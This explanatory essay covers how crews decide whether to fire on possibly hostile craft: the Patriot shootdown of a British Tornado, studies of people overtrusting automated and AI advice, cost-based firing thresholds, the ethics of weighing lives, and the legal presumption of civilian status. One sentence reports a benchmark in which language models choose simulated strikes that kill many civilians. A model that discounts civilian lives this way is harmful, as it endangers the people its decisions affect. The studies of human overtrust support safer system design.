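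The fullest public account of the first case is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Early on March 23, a British Tornado returning from Iraq was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer used the jet's flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to a friend-or-foe radio signal. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending jet met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

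The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They sent a friend-or-foe query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen in the jet. The computer had already used the missing reply to classify the jet, so the crew's query gave them no independent evidence.

The Tornado sent no identifying reply because its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Allied aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio. The board thought a wider view of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

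The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its rules. The Register (2004) quotes a harsher description, "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology". The Ministry of Defence calls the crew fully trained, but says the training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. More training of the same kind might therefore have made the crew even quicker to fire.

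Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, was flying the second jet. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the two losses as similar. The Tornado's attackers read their display correctly, but the display was wrong. This differs from the 1988 case of USS Vincennes, whose crew misread an altitude that was displayed correctly.

### Trusting a faulty aid

Psychologists call relying too much on a machine automation bias, or misuse, and rejecting its good advice algorithm aversion, or disuse. Dzindolet (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, measured both. 91 college students looked at 226 slides of military terrain and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some had an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability, averaging 27%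 compared with 13% for disuse.

The error with the higher rate need not cause the most mistakes, because the totals also depend on how often the aid is right. Suppose people followed 27% of the aid's wrong answers and rejected 13% of its right ones, whatever its reliability. With the aid that was right 90% of the time, they would make about 6 mistakes by trusting it and 26 by overruling it. With the aid that was right 60% of the time, they would make about 24 by trusting it and 18 by overruling it.

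How much people trust an aid also depends on what they can see for themselves. Kogler (2003) tested this with live ammunition in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*. Twelve American military police soldiers fired at pop-up targets that stayed up for three or four seconds. In each trial, ten targets had an enemy camouflage pattern and five had a friendly one. When a soldier queried a target with a switch on the rifle, a headset played "friend" or "unknown". The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and they knew how reliable the aid was.

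With the darkest goggles and no aid, the soldiers shot 68% of the friends. With an aid that recognized every friend, they shot none in 180 chances, whichever goggles they wore. Another aid recognized only 60% of friends. When the soldiers used it with the clear goggles, they relied mainly on their eyes and did not shoot significantly more friends than with the perfect aid. With the darkest goggles, they relied mainly on the aid and shot friends it had labeled "unknown". Even so, with those goggles the faulty aid was better than none. Someone who obeyed it completely would have shot 40% of the friends, compared with the 68% that the soldiers shot without an aid.

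Even the perfect version of the aid would not have protected civilians, because such aids recognize only people who carry the right transponder. They label everyone else "unknown", whether that person is a fisherman or an attacker.

Old data can cause the same errors as a faulty transponder. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, gave 24 volunteers two aids in a shooting game. One was a rifle light that turned blue when the player queried a friend, and the other was a handheld map that showed friends as blue dots. Both raised the hit rate and lowered the false-alarm rate, by about the same amount. In a second experiment, the map ran ten seconds late for part of the session. Players then shot significantly more friends, even when they knew about the delay. A person walks about 14 meters in ten seconds,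 so friends appeared where the map showed nobody, and players who knew the map was late still didn't know where their friends had gone. According to Bryant and Smith, real tracking systems typically lag by several minutes.

An aid's false alarms can even make people miss real targets. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) studied augmented reality, which draws labels over what the user sees. They asked 140 students and online workers, none of them recruited as soldiers, to click on every tank in pictures of grassland. One group used a system that left some tanks unmarked, while the other used one that marked every tank but also put tank icons over some houses.

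The unmarked tanks never made people do worse than they did without the system, because people searched longer to make up for the errors. The false icons made people search less. Those participants were more than four times as likely as the other group to miss a tank, although every tank had an icon over it, and twice as likely to click on something harmless. Both groups trusted their systems about equally, so people may not notice how much false icons hurt their performance. Soldiers would probably try harder than someone earning $3 for an online task, but Monfort and colleagues expect soldiers' attention to fail too during a long watch.

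### Advice that people could not check

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants imagined controlling an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot that admitted it could make mistakes gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

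| | 135 students | 423 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |

The fall in accuracy applies only to the half of trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, almost everyone kept their answer, so average accuracy across all trials fell by about half as much. Accuracy can drop below 50% because someone who is right 65% of the time and reverses every answer will be right only 35%. The robot's body made little difference. Students trusted a life-sized robot no more than a projected one, and online participants reversed 65% of their answers even when the advice came in a text box.

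Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task "bears no resemblance" to real military procedures and that the participants had no relevant expertise. The task also tested memory for symbols, and participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

Another objection is that it was reasonable for participants to change their minds if they thought the robot was good at the task. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 85% of the time. When they disagree, only one of them can be right, and the participant should expect it to be the robot 69% of the time. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

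Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have recognized that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time, but 12 trials were too few for that. Even a robot that was right 85% of the time would have about a one in five chance of disagreeing with this participant in at least six of 12 trials. The experiment shows that people readily assume a machine is competent, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that they ignore evidence to the contrary.

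Participants were less willing to switch from "civilians" to "enemies" than the other way around, so the bad advice probably caused more misses than false alarms.

### Advice that people could check

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from a 2022 survey in nine countries, who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was equally likely to be correct or incorrect, and could change their answer. The main comparison uses only the easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against a printed guide to the aircraft's features.

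| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, all easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, only trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer after correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also paid more attention to what they were told about the adviser's testing, changing 8.5% of their answers when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to the public. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are accurate, but in this experiment the advisers described as well tested were right no more often than the others.

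The comparison has weaknesses. The surveys were three years apart, and ordinary people became much more familiar with AI in that time. The public also did little better than guessing in the practice rounds, so they had less reason to trust their own judgment. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the adjustment cannot separate the effect of military training from other differences between cadets and the public.

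Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as rejection of good advice, equally common in both groups. The counts suggest that it mostly measures how often people kept a correct answer that the AI had agreed with. The cadets should have had about 524 easy trials with AI advice, and the percentages use 516, so they seem to include trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. Keeping the answer in those trials would then count as rejecting the advice. The study is good evidence that the cadets resisted wrong advice better, but it does not show how often either group turned down good advice.

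Labels imitating an AI's output made little difference to Australian officer cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. In Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues' *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, 54 cadets watched 20-second videos in which someone approached their colleagues and produced a rifle, a handgun, a phone or a camera. They had to shoot only if they saw hostile intent. The on-screen labels were correct, incorrect or absent. Cadets made the right decision 79% of the time with correct labels, 78% with none and 76% with incorrect ones, and the differences were not significant. Another 27 cadets watched darker, blurrier versions, again with no significant effect, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group that small.

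Many of the cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. They were right to, because half of the labels were wrong, so the labels contained no useful information. The robot's advice was just as worthless, but the cadets could see the labels' mistakes on the screen.

Even when the video was clear, cadets often mistook an oddly shaped camera for a weapon. The researchers had chosen the camera because soldiers meet unfamiliar objects in real operations. In their statistical model, a cadet watching a clear video had a 94% chance of deciding correctly about a uniformed figure with a rifle, but only a 32% chance if the figure held the camera, so about two in three would have shot a harmless person. The paper nevertheless concludes that the cadets hesitated to shoot, because 96% of decisions were correct when they should have held fire and only 69% when they should have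 fired. Those percentages contradict the camera result. They would fit if 96% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire and 69% of their decisions to shoot were correct, which would mean that 31% of their decisions to shoot were false alarms.

### What a second judge can add

A second judge improves a decision only by contributing evidence that the first lacks. Signal detection theory shows how much this can help. If an operator and a machine have independent evidence and someone weighs it correctly, their combined sensitivity is:

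combined d′ = √(machine d′² + operator d′²)

A machine with a d′ of 2 and an operator with a d′ of 1 have a combined d′ of about 2.2. With the threshold midway between the bell curves, this reduces both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate from 16% to 13%. An operator as good as the machine would reduce both to 8%. An operator who has no information beyond what the machine has already used well can only move the threshold. An operator who ignores the machine replaces its d′ with his own, which makes the classifications less accurate if his is lower.

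In the earlier strait example, 10 of 1,000 boats were attackers, and the software caught about 8 of them while raising about 158 false alarms. Suppose a camera shows fishing nets on 60% of the harmless boats and 6% of the attackers, regardless of how the boats moved. A reviewer with the camera cancels an alarm if he sees nets.

| Reviewer | Attackers still flagged | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|
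| Approves everything | 8 | 158 |
| Sees only the software's data and demands a higher score | 5 | 23 |
| Has the camera and time to check every alarm | 8 | 63 |
| Has the camera and time to check one alarm in four | 8 | 135 |

The stricter reviewer removes the most false alarms but lets three more attackers through. The camera lets a reviewer remove 95 false alarms while missing almost no additional attackers, as long as he has time to look. If he can check only a quarter of the alarms, most of that benefit disappears.

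Operators need both time and evidence to catch a false alarm. Participants in the drone game could deliberate for as long as they liked, but the symbols they needed were gone. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and couldn't see the wider air traffic. Waiting would probably have given them new evidence, since the Tornado was about to change course, but it could have killed them if the object had been a real missile.

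Local knowledge can also give an operator evidence that the software lacks. A sailor who knows that skiffs near Yemen follow large ships to catch tuna can explain a skiff's approach even if the software has no examples of that behavior. A reviewer without that knowledge may repeat the software's mistake of classifying the skiff as hostile.

A reviewer's experience with the machine also affects how carefully they check its alarms. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct alarms has little reason to examine the next one closely. In the strait, reviewers would instead be tempted to dismiss alarms, because about 19 in 20 there are false. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about 95% of the time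 but would let every attacker through.

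## Where should the threshold lie when the two errors differ in cost?

When one error does far more harm than the other, it is better to put a cost on each error and pick the threshold with the lowest expected cost, meaning the average cost over many similar cases. Counting errors works poorly because dismissing every alarm in the strait would be correct about 95% of the time but would let every attacker through.

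### The least-cost rule

Suppose a crew can only fire at an approaching boat or leave it alone. Let P be the probability that the boat is hostile given all the evidence, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F, because it is a mistake only if the boat is harmless. Leaving the boat alone has an expected cost of P × M. Firing is cheaper when:

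P > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the rule can favor firing at a boat that is probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a milder example, in which a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Correct decisions also have costs, since stopping a real attacker usually means killing him. Elkan shows that this doesn't change the form of the rule, because the rule depends only on differences between costs. M is the amount by which a miss is worse than a hit, and F is the amount by which a false alarm is worse than leaving a harmless boat alone. All the costs must be measured from the same baseline. A captain who counts a hit as a gain of 10 for saving the ship and a miss as a cost of 10 for losing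 it has counted the ship twice and doubled M.

The rule can also be written for the likelihood ratio, which is more convenient when the base rate changes. If p is the base rate, the crew should fire when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

The table applies this to a system with a d′ of 2, in waters where 1% of boats are hostile and F is 1.

| Cost of a miss | Probability threshold | Likelihood ratio needed | Attackers caught | Harmless boats flagged | Flags that are false |
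|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99 | 10% | 0.05% | About 1 in 3 |
| 10 | 9% | 9.9 | 44% | 1.6% | About 4 in 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 | 84% | 16% | About 19 in 20 |

If the two errors are equally bad, the system should hardly ever call anything hostile. The threshold in the last row nearly matches the middle threshold from the earlier strait example, so a navy that used it to decide when to fire would be acting as if one missed attacker were as bad as about 100 false alarms.

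A d′ of 2 is also a fairly generous assumption. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns) collects d′ values for tests in other fields, and most lie between 1 and 2. Tornado forecasts score about 1.0 and eyewitness identification of faces about 0.8.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the least-cost formula to decide which computer-security alerts to escalate, and adds a rule that also escalates very uncertain alerts slightly below the threshold. The extra rule is sensible when escalation means that somebody investigates, but if escalation meant opening fire, the rule would make uncertainty a reason to shoot.

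### Adding a warning

Crews have options between firing and doing nothing, such as giving a warning. Doctors similarly choose whether to treat a patient, order a test or do neither, and Pauker and Kassirer derived thresholds for that choice in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

Suppose that F is 1, M is 10 and a warning costs 0.05. Suppose also that the warning always settles the matter, because every harmless boat turns away and every attacker keeps coming, with enough time left to stop him. The expected costs are then:

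- fire: 1 − P
- leave alone: 10 × P
- warn: 0.05

Warning the boat has a lower expected loss than leaving it alone when P, the probability that the boat is hostile, is above 0.5%, and a lower expected loss than firing when P is below 95%. If warning had not been an option, the crew would have fired whenever P was above 9%.

The upper threshold is 1 − (warning cost / F), so it doesn't depend on M. A captain who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should start warning at a 0.05% probability of hostility instead of 0.5%, but should still hold fire up to 95%. Fear of a miss justifies firing earlier only if warnings can fail.

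They can, of course. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the two thresholds for an imperfect medical test. In naval terms, let a be the share of attackers that ignore the warning, h the share of harmless boats that ignore it, and W its cost. If the crew fires at every boat that ignores the warning and spares the rest, it should warn when P lies between:

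lower threshold = (hF + W) / (hF + aM)

upper threshold = ((1 − h)F − W) / ((1 − h)F + (1 − a)M)

| Attackers that ignore it | Harmless boats that ignore it | Warn when the probability is between |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% and 95% |
| 95% | 10% | 1.6% and 61% |
| 90% | 66% | 7% and 22% |

The last row uses the earlier figures for a warning that most harmless people miss or misunderstand. Such a warning is nearly useless, so under the least-cost rule the crew would fire without warning at a boat that is 75% likely to be harmless. It is therefore worth finding out how well real warnings work before setting a threshold for firing.

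Delay has a similar effect. An attacker who gets close enough to strike during the warning counts as one the warning failed to expose. If this happens with 1% of attackers and the warning otherwise works perfectly, the upper threshold falls from 95% to 86% when M is 10, and to 48% when M is 100.

A boat's reaction to a warning also comes in degrees, since it may turn at once, slow down or speed up. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that doctors test too little if they treat a graded result as simply positive or negative, because they overlook the option of requiring a stronger result when a patient is probably healthy. A crew could likewise require a more alarming reaction before treating a boat that looked harmless at first as hostile, which makes warnings useful over a wider range than the table suggests.

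Military identification systems can have still more steps. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, Institute for Defense Analyses, 1999) uses five labels from a system then in development for Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system. The labels run from "friend" through three kinds of "unknown" to "hostile", and in general only "hostile" leads to an attack. Ralston derives a likelihood ratio for each boundary between labels from the base rate and the error costs.

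His example combines four sources of evidence, including a friend-or-foe query and visual observation, with invented accuracies and costs. When 90% of aircraft are friends, the label "hostile" requires evidence at least 81 times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a friend. Only 13% of hostile aircraft and 0.06% of friends receive that label. Another 65% of hostile aircraft are labeled "unknown-assume enemy", which keeps attention on them without an attack.

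When 99% of aircraft are friends, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign, the best rule never declares anything hostile. The required ratio rises from 81 to 891, but the highest possible ratio, when all four sources point to an enemy, is only 270.

Intermediate labels help only if crews act on them differently, and Admiral Crowe thought that Vincennes could not have done so in 1988.

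### When the inputs are wrong

The rule gives the lowest expected cost only if its probabilities are right. In the earlier example, double counting radio silence and the missing AIS signal raised a boat's probability of being hostile from about 6% to 11%. With M at 10 and no warning available, the threshold is 9%, so the double counting alone would have changed the decision from holding fire to firing on the boat.

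Elkan notes that programs which treat cues as independent usually rank cases well, even though their probabilities are too extreme. He recommends keeping the ranking and choosing the cut-off that works best on known cases. This is harder for a navy, which may have ten known attackers, than for a bank, which has thousands of known frauds.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a decision with one threshold needs good calibration only at that threshold, so that cases scored above it belong above it. The option to warn makes this harder because it gives the crew two thresholds. A model that is accurate around 9% may be badly wrong around 0.5% and 95%, and there will be few recorded attackers to check it against at either threshold.

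A wrong base rate can be just as harmful. Suppose a crew with a d′ of 2 and an M of 10 sets its threshold for waters where 1% of boats are hostile. The table shows the total cost, measured in false alarms, over 10,000 boats if the true share is different.

| True share of attackers | Threshold set for 1% | Correct threshold | Never firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 215 | 95 | 100 |
| 1% | 716 | 716 | 1,000 |
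| 10% | 5,725 | 3,008 | 10,000 |

In the first row, the crew would do less than half as much harm if it never fired. In the last row, the threshold is too cautious and nearly doubles the harm. Elkan and Flores and colleagues both derive a correction for a new base rate, but it requires a single figure for that rate, and a navy often knows only a range. In that case, Flores and colleagues recommend calibrating the model across the band of scores where the threshold might fall and judging it by the average harm over that range.

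### What belongs in the costs

The values of M and F used so far are illustrative. Ralston expects real values to depend heavily on "subjective command judgments", because they must account for the attacker's weapons, the strength of the ship's defenses and the political consequences of shooting a friend.

A natural first measure of cost is lives lost. The attacks on USS Cole and on crew members from USS Firebolt killed an average of ten people, and the gunfire off Dubai killed one, which gives the ratio used above. Three incidents are too few to establish a ratio, and it would change with the number of people aboard the boat. If a false alarm killed all six people aboard a larger fishing boat, the threshold would rise from 9% to 38%. The ratio also assumes that a crew can't correct a miss. A crew that holds fire at 1,000 meters can usually reassess the boat at 500 meters, so M should include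 only the extra danger from waiting.

The risk of escalation can outweigh the deaths in the encounter itself. If a mistaken shooting has a one in 1,000 chance of starting a war that kills 10,000 people, that adds ten expected deaths to F and raises the threshold to 52%. A successful attack on a warship could also start such a war, and if that chance were also one in 1,000, the threshold would be 35%. Nobody can estimate these chances well, yet they change the answer more than most sensor improvements would. They also depend on the opponent, since a state that backs a maritime militia may welcome a mistaken shooting.

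A crew or a fleet also applies its threshold repeatedly, so even a small risk of a false alarm in each encounter becomes close to a certainty over a deployment. With a 1.6% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 80% after 100 harmless boats.

False alarms also affect how people respond to later alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a steering task while an imperfect alert warned them of possible collisions. In one experiment, the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms in 80 events. In another, a lower threshold gave four misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots followed the second alert less readily, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers are justified in accepting extra false alarms. This may not hold in the strait,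 because only about 28% of the second alert's warnings were false, compared with 95% of the alarms at the middle threshold. A crew might soon ignore alarms that are false so often.

Opponents also learn from repetition, and an attacker who works out the threshold can stay just below it. To counter this, the US Transportation Security Administration selects airline passengers for quicker screening partly at random, so that no risk score guarantees it. Scurich and colleagues calculate that, with a d′ of 2, moderate randomness nearly doubles the expected cost of errors, from 0.16 to 0.30 per passenger. A navy could reasonably choose at random which low-scoring boats to inspect, but choosing at random which ones to fire on would be indefensible.

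### Whose lives count for how much

Applying the rule requires deciding how much a sailor's life counts relative to a fisherman's. Suppose 1,000 boats approach and ten of them are attackers. Each false alarm kills one fisherman, and each miss kills ten sailors. The system again has a d′ of 2, and the crew cannot warn anyone.

| Weight of a sailor's life | Probability threshold | Fishermen killed | Sailors killed | Total |
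|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of a fisherman's | 23% | 3 | 76 | 79 |
| Equal | 9% | 16 | 56 | 72 |
| Three times a fisherman's | 3% | 55 | 34 | 89 |

The simplest argument for weighting sailors' and fishermen's deaths equally is that it results in the fewest deaths. Tripling the weight on sailors' deaths saves about 22 sailors but kills about 39 more fishermen.

The best-known case for favoring one's own forces comes from the philosopher Asa Kasher and the retired Israeli general Amos Yadlin. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) argue that a democracy's highest duty is to protect its citizens, and that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, in Israel often a conscript. A soldier who asks why the state is risking his life deserves a compelling answer, and they don't think the safety of a terrorist's neighbors is one. They also place the main responsibility for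 civilian deaths on fighters who pose as civilians. They accept a duty to reduce harm to those neighbors, but in earlier work they ranked it below the safety of soldiers unless the state effectively controls the area. No navy controls foreign fishermen in an international strait, so this ranking would put the navy's crew first.

The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer argue that civilians' nationality is irrelevant to how much risk soldiers should accept to avoid harming them. In their example, retold by Luban (2011) in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, Hezbollah fighters have seized an Israeli kibbutz and the army has to retake it. The people inside are Israelis in the first version, then American supporters of Israel, then American critics of Israel, and finally Lebanese villagers brought in as human shields. Each change seems too small to alter how much risk the soldiers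 should accept, so they should accept as much for the villagers as for the Israelis.

*Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* states a test under which a commander should judge the acceptable harm as if the civilians were citizens of his own state. At sea, a captain could ask whether he would raise the threshold if the boat's crew were his compatriots. If so, he is discounting foreign lives. The test does not settle how a sailor's life compares with a civilian's, because someone could pass it and still value a sailor's life three times as much as any civilian's.

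Walzer himself argues that soldiers must accept some extra risk. He uses the case of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars where German soldiers might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first in case civilians were inside, although Germans could have come out shooting. Walzer thought anyone should expect this of a soldier and did not consider it heroism. Like the crew in the strait, Richards did not know who was in front of him, and he risked some of his own safety to find out. In the formulas above, he accepted a value of *a* slightly below 100%.

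Kasher and Yadlin's argument from blame applies less well in the strait. A disguised attacker may be responsible for the danger he creates for fishermen, but that doesn't make a fisherman's death a smaller loss. Often there is no disguised attacker, as off Dubai, where everyone in the boat was fishing. Their argument about conscripts is also weaker for a navy of volunteers. The duty to protect one's own citizens is harder to dismiss and could justify giving some extra weight to sailors' lives.

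A crew cannot justify giving unlimited weight to its own sailors' lives. The threshold for firing is F / (F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. As the weight on a sailor's life grows, M grows and the threshold shrinks toward zero, until the crew fires on any vessel, however unlikely it is to be hostile. Luban likewise argues that a rule against disproportionate civilian harm would be pointless if protecting soldiers always took priority. Walzer (2016) accuses Kasher and Yadlin of giving soldiers that absolute priority, and sums up the additional risk they would require of soldiers as "zero". But they also require proportionality, which Walzer argues will sometimes rule out the attack that is safer for soldiers, so they cannot consistently treat every additional risk as excessive.

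Some people would give sailors' deaths more weight because sailors are also useful to the war effort. Luban objects that this counts the soldier twice, as a person and as an asset, while counting everyone else once. Luban also rejects the argument that a country must avoid casualties because its public will not tolerate them. Under that argument, the less willing a country was to fight, the less it would owe foreign civilians. But if the loss of the ship would expose other people to attack, their expected deaths belong in M.

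The opposite view gives less weight to sailors, who are armed, trained and paid to face danger, than to fishermen. The philosopher McMahan notes that many commentators think the United States and its allies already put civilians' safety too far ahead of their own soldiers' lives and missions. He himself thinks critics were right to fault NATO's air war over Kosovo and Israel's operation in Gaza for how they balanced the risk to soldiers against the risk to civilians.

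Warnings make the disagreement over how much weight to give sailors less important. If a warning always works, the threshold for firing is 95% regardless of that weight. If 1% of attackers get through during the warning, the threshold is 86% with equal weights and 73% with triple weight for sailors. Without a warning, tripling the weight for sailors cuts the threshold by two thirds.

### Refusing to set a price

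Another objection is that nobody should weigh these lives against each other at all. With M at 10, the rule permits firing at a boat that is 90% likely to be harmless. The fisherman aboard has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, and saving lives on average does not justify killing him. The formula also treats a fisherman killed by the crew and a sailor killed by an attacker as the same kind of loss, although most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death. A planner could multiply F to reflect this, but enough sailors' lives would still outweigh the fisherman's right, which the objection does not allow.

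Engineers sometimes avoid weighting the two errors by harm because they don't know how harmful each one is. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, sets thresholds from acceptable error rates instead, and lets the system decline to label a limited share of targets. Ralston describes a similar option, with a 1% limit on each kind of error. Even a system with mediocre sensors can meet such limits, but it then often gives no label.

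A limit on the false-alarm rate, though, implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the strait, a 1% limit with a d′ of 2 would catch 37% of attackers. That threshold minimizes expected harm if a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm. If attackers became ten times rarer, the same limit would imply that a miss was 70 times as bad, even though nobody had changed their mind about the value of a life. Even at the original share of attackers, the system would call only 1% of harmless boats hostile, but about 73% of the boats it called hostile would be harmless.

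Software can also weight harms in ways that nobody specified. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures the average number of simulated civilian deaths in the strikes that language models choose against civilian and dual-use targets. A high average suggests that a model gives civilian lives little weight, although the figure also depends on which strikes the simulation offers.

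Requiring a minimum probability of hostility for each boat fits the moral objection better. The crew could fire only if it were, say, 95% sure that the boat was hostile, however much harm a miss might do. The law has its own standards of certainty, but any high standard poses the same practical difficulty. With a d′ of 2 and 1% of boats hostile, the sensors alone would give 95% certainty for only about three attackers in 1,000. A navy with such a rule would need other evidence to defend its ships, from warnings, closer looks or additional sensors. In Ralston's example, three more independent sources of modest quality reduce the share of friends declared hostile from about 1% to 0.2%, while the system still catches half of the enemies.

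## What does the law require when there is doubt?

The law of armed conflict lets a force attack fighters and military objects but not civilians. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, provides that anyone whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not being used for military action. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States has not.

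The Protocol does not define "doubt". Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, recount that Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted the presumption to last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose the person was about to commit a hostile act. The other delegates rejected this proposal, which would have made something like hostile intent part of the rule.

The Protocol has two gaps for boats. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, point out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the presumption for objects does not cover means of transport, because armies and civilians both use them. The rule about persons would still protect the crew on land or in port, but Article 49(3) limits these rules to warfare that may affect civilians on land. On the usual reading, they do not apply when a warship fires at a boat in a strait,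 so the crew's protection depends on customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow from a sense of legal obligation. Nasu and Watts call the presumption's place in customary law unsettled, while Michael Schmitt, in another post in the same series, considers it established.

In earlier versions of its Law of War Manual, the US Defense Department denied that the law requires commanders to presume civilian status when in doubt. It argued that such a presumption would demand unrealistic certainty and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. In *Misdirected*, the law professor Haque (2017) called this position unreasonable and dangerous. The department reversed its position on July 31, 2023. Commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected, with no exception for boats, unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then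 the department's top lawyer, calls this a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

The new manual still permits an attack despite some doubt, if commanders decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. Critics consider its requirements too strict in some ways and too lax in others. Nasu and Watts object that the manual presumes civilian status in every decision, whereas the Protocol does so only when there is doubt. They ask whether a soldier may aim before overcoming the presumption. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) warns that the change could endanger civilians and soldiers alike. A lawyer who advised commanders complains in the same Articles of War series that doubt almost always exists, and that the manual does not explain how much certainty is needed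 to overcome the presumption.

The people who would apply the rule have also changed. Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gutted its program for reducing civilian harm and may now restore part of it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

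### Firing on behavior alone

A captain who fires at an approaching boat usually relies on self-defense. The US standing rules of engagement of 2005, parts of which are public, give commanders both the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The threatened force must be imminent, which the rules say "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The captain judges this from all the facts known at the time. The captain does not need to know whose boat it is, but should give a warning if time and circumstances permit.

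In a war, senior authorities can also declare an enemy force hostile. Units may then attack its members because they belong to that force, without waiting for a threat. The table compares the two grounds for firing.

| Boat | Planned attack in a war | Self-defense |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat at anchor, crew mending nets | Forbidden unless information indicates a military role | No threat, so no right to fire |
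| The same boat racing silently at a warship | Allowed only if the evidence shows that it has become a military target | Allowed if the captain reasonably infers an imminent attack |
| Enemy navy's patrol boat at anchor | Allowed | No threat, so no right to fire |

Suppose officers planning strikes examine a fishing boat at dawn and find nothing suspicious except gaps in its AIS record. They must not attack it. At noon the boat turns toward a warship at 30 knots and ignores the radio. The warship's captain may now fire, although he knows no more about the boat's owner or cargo than the planners did.

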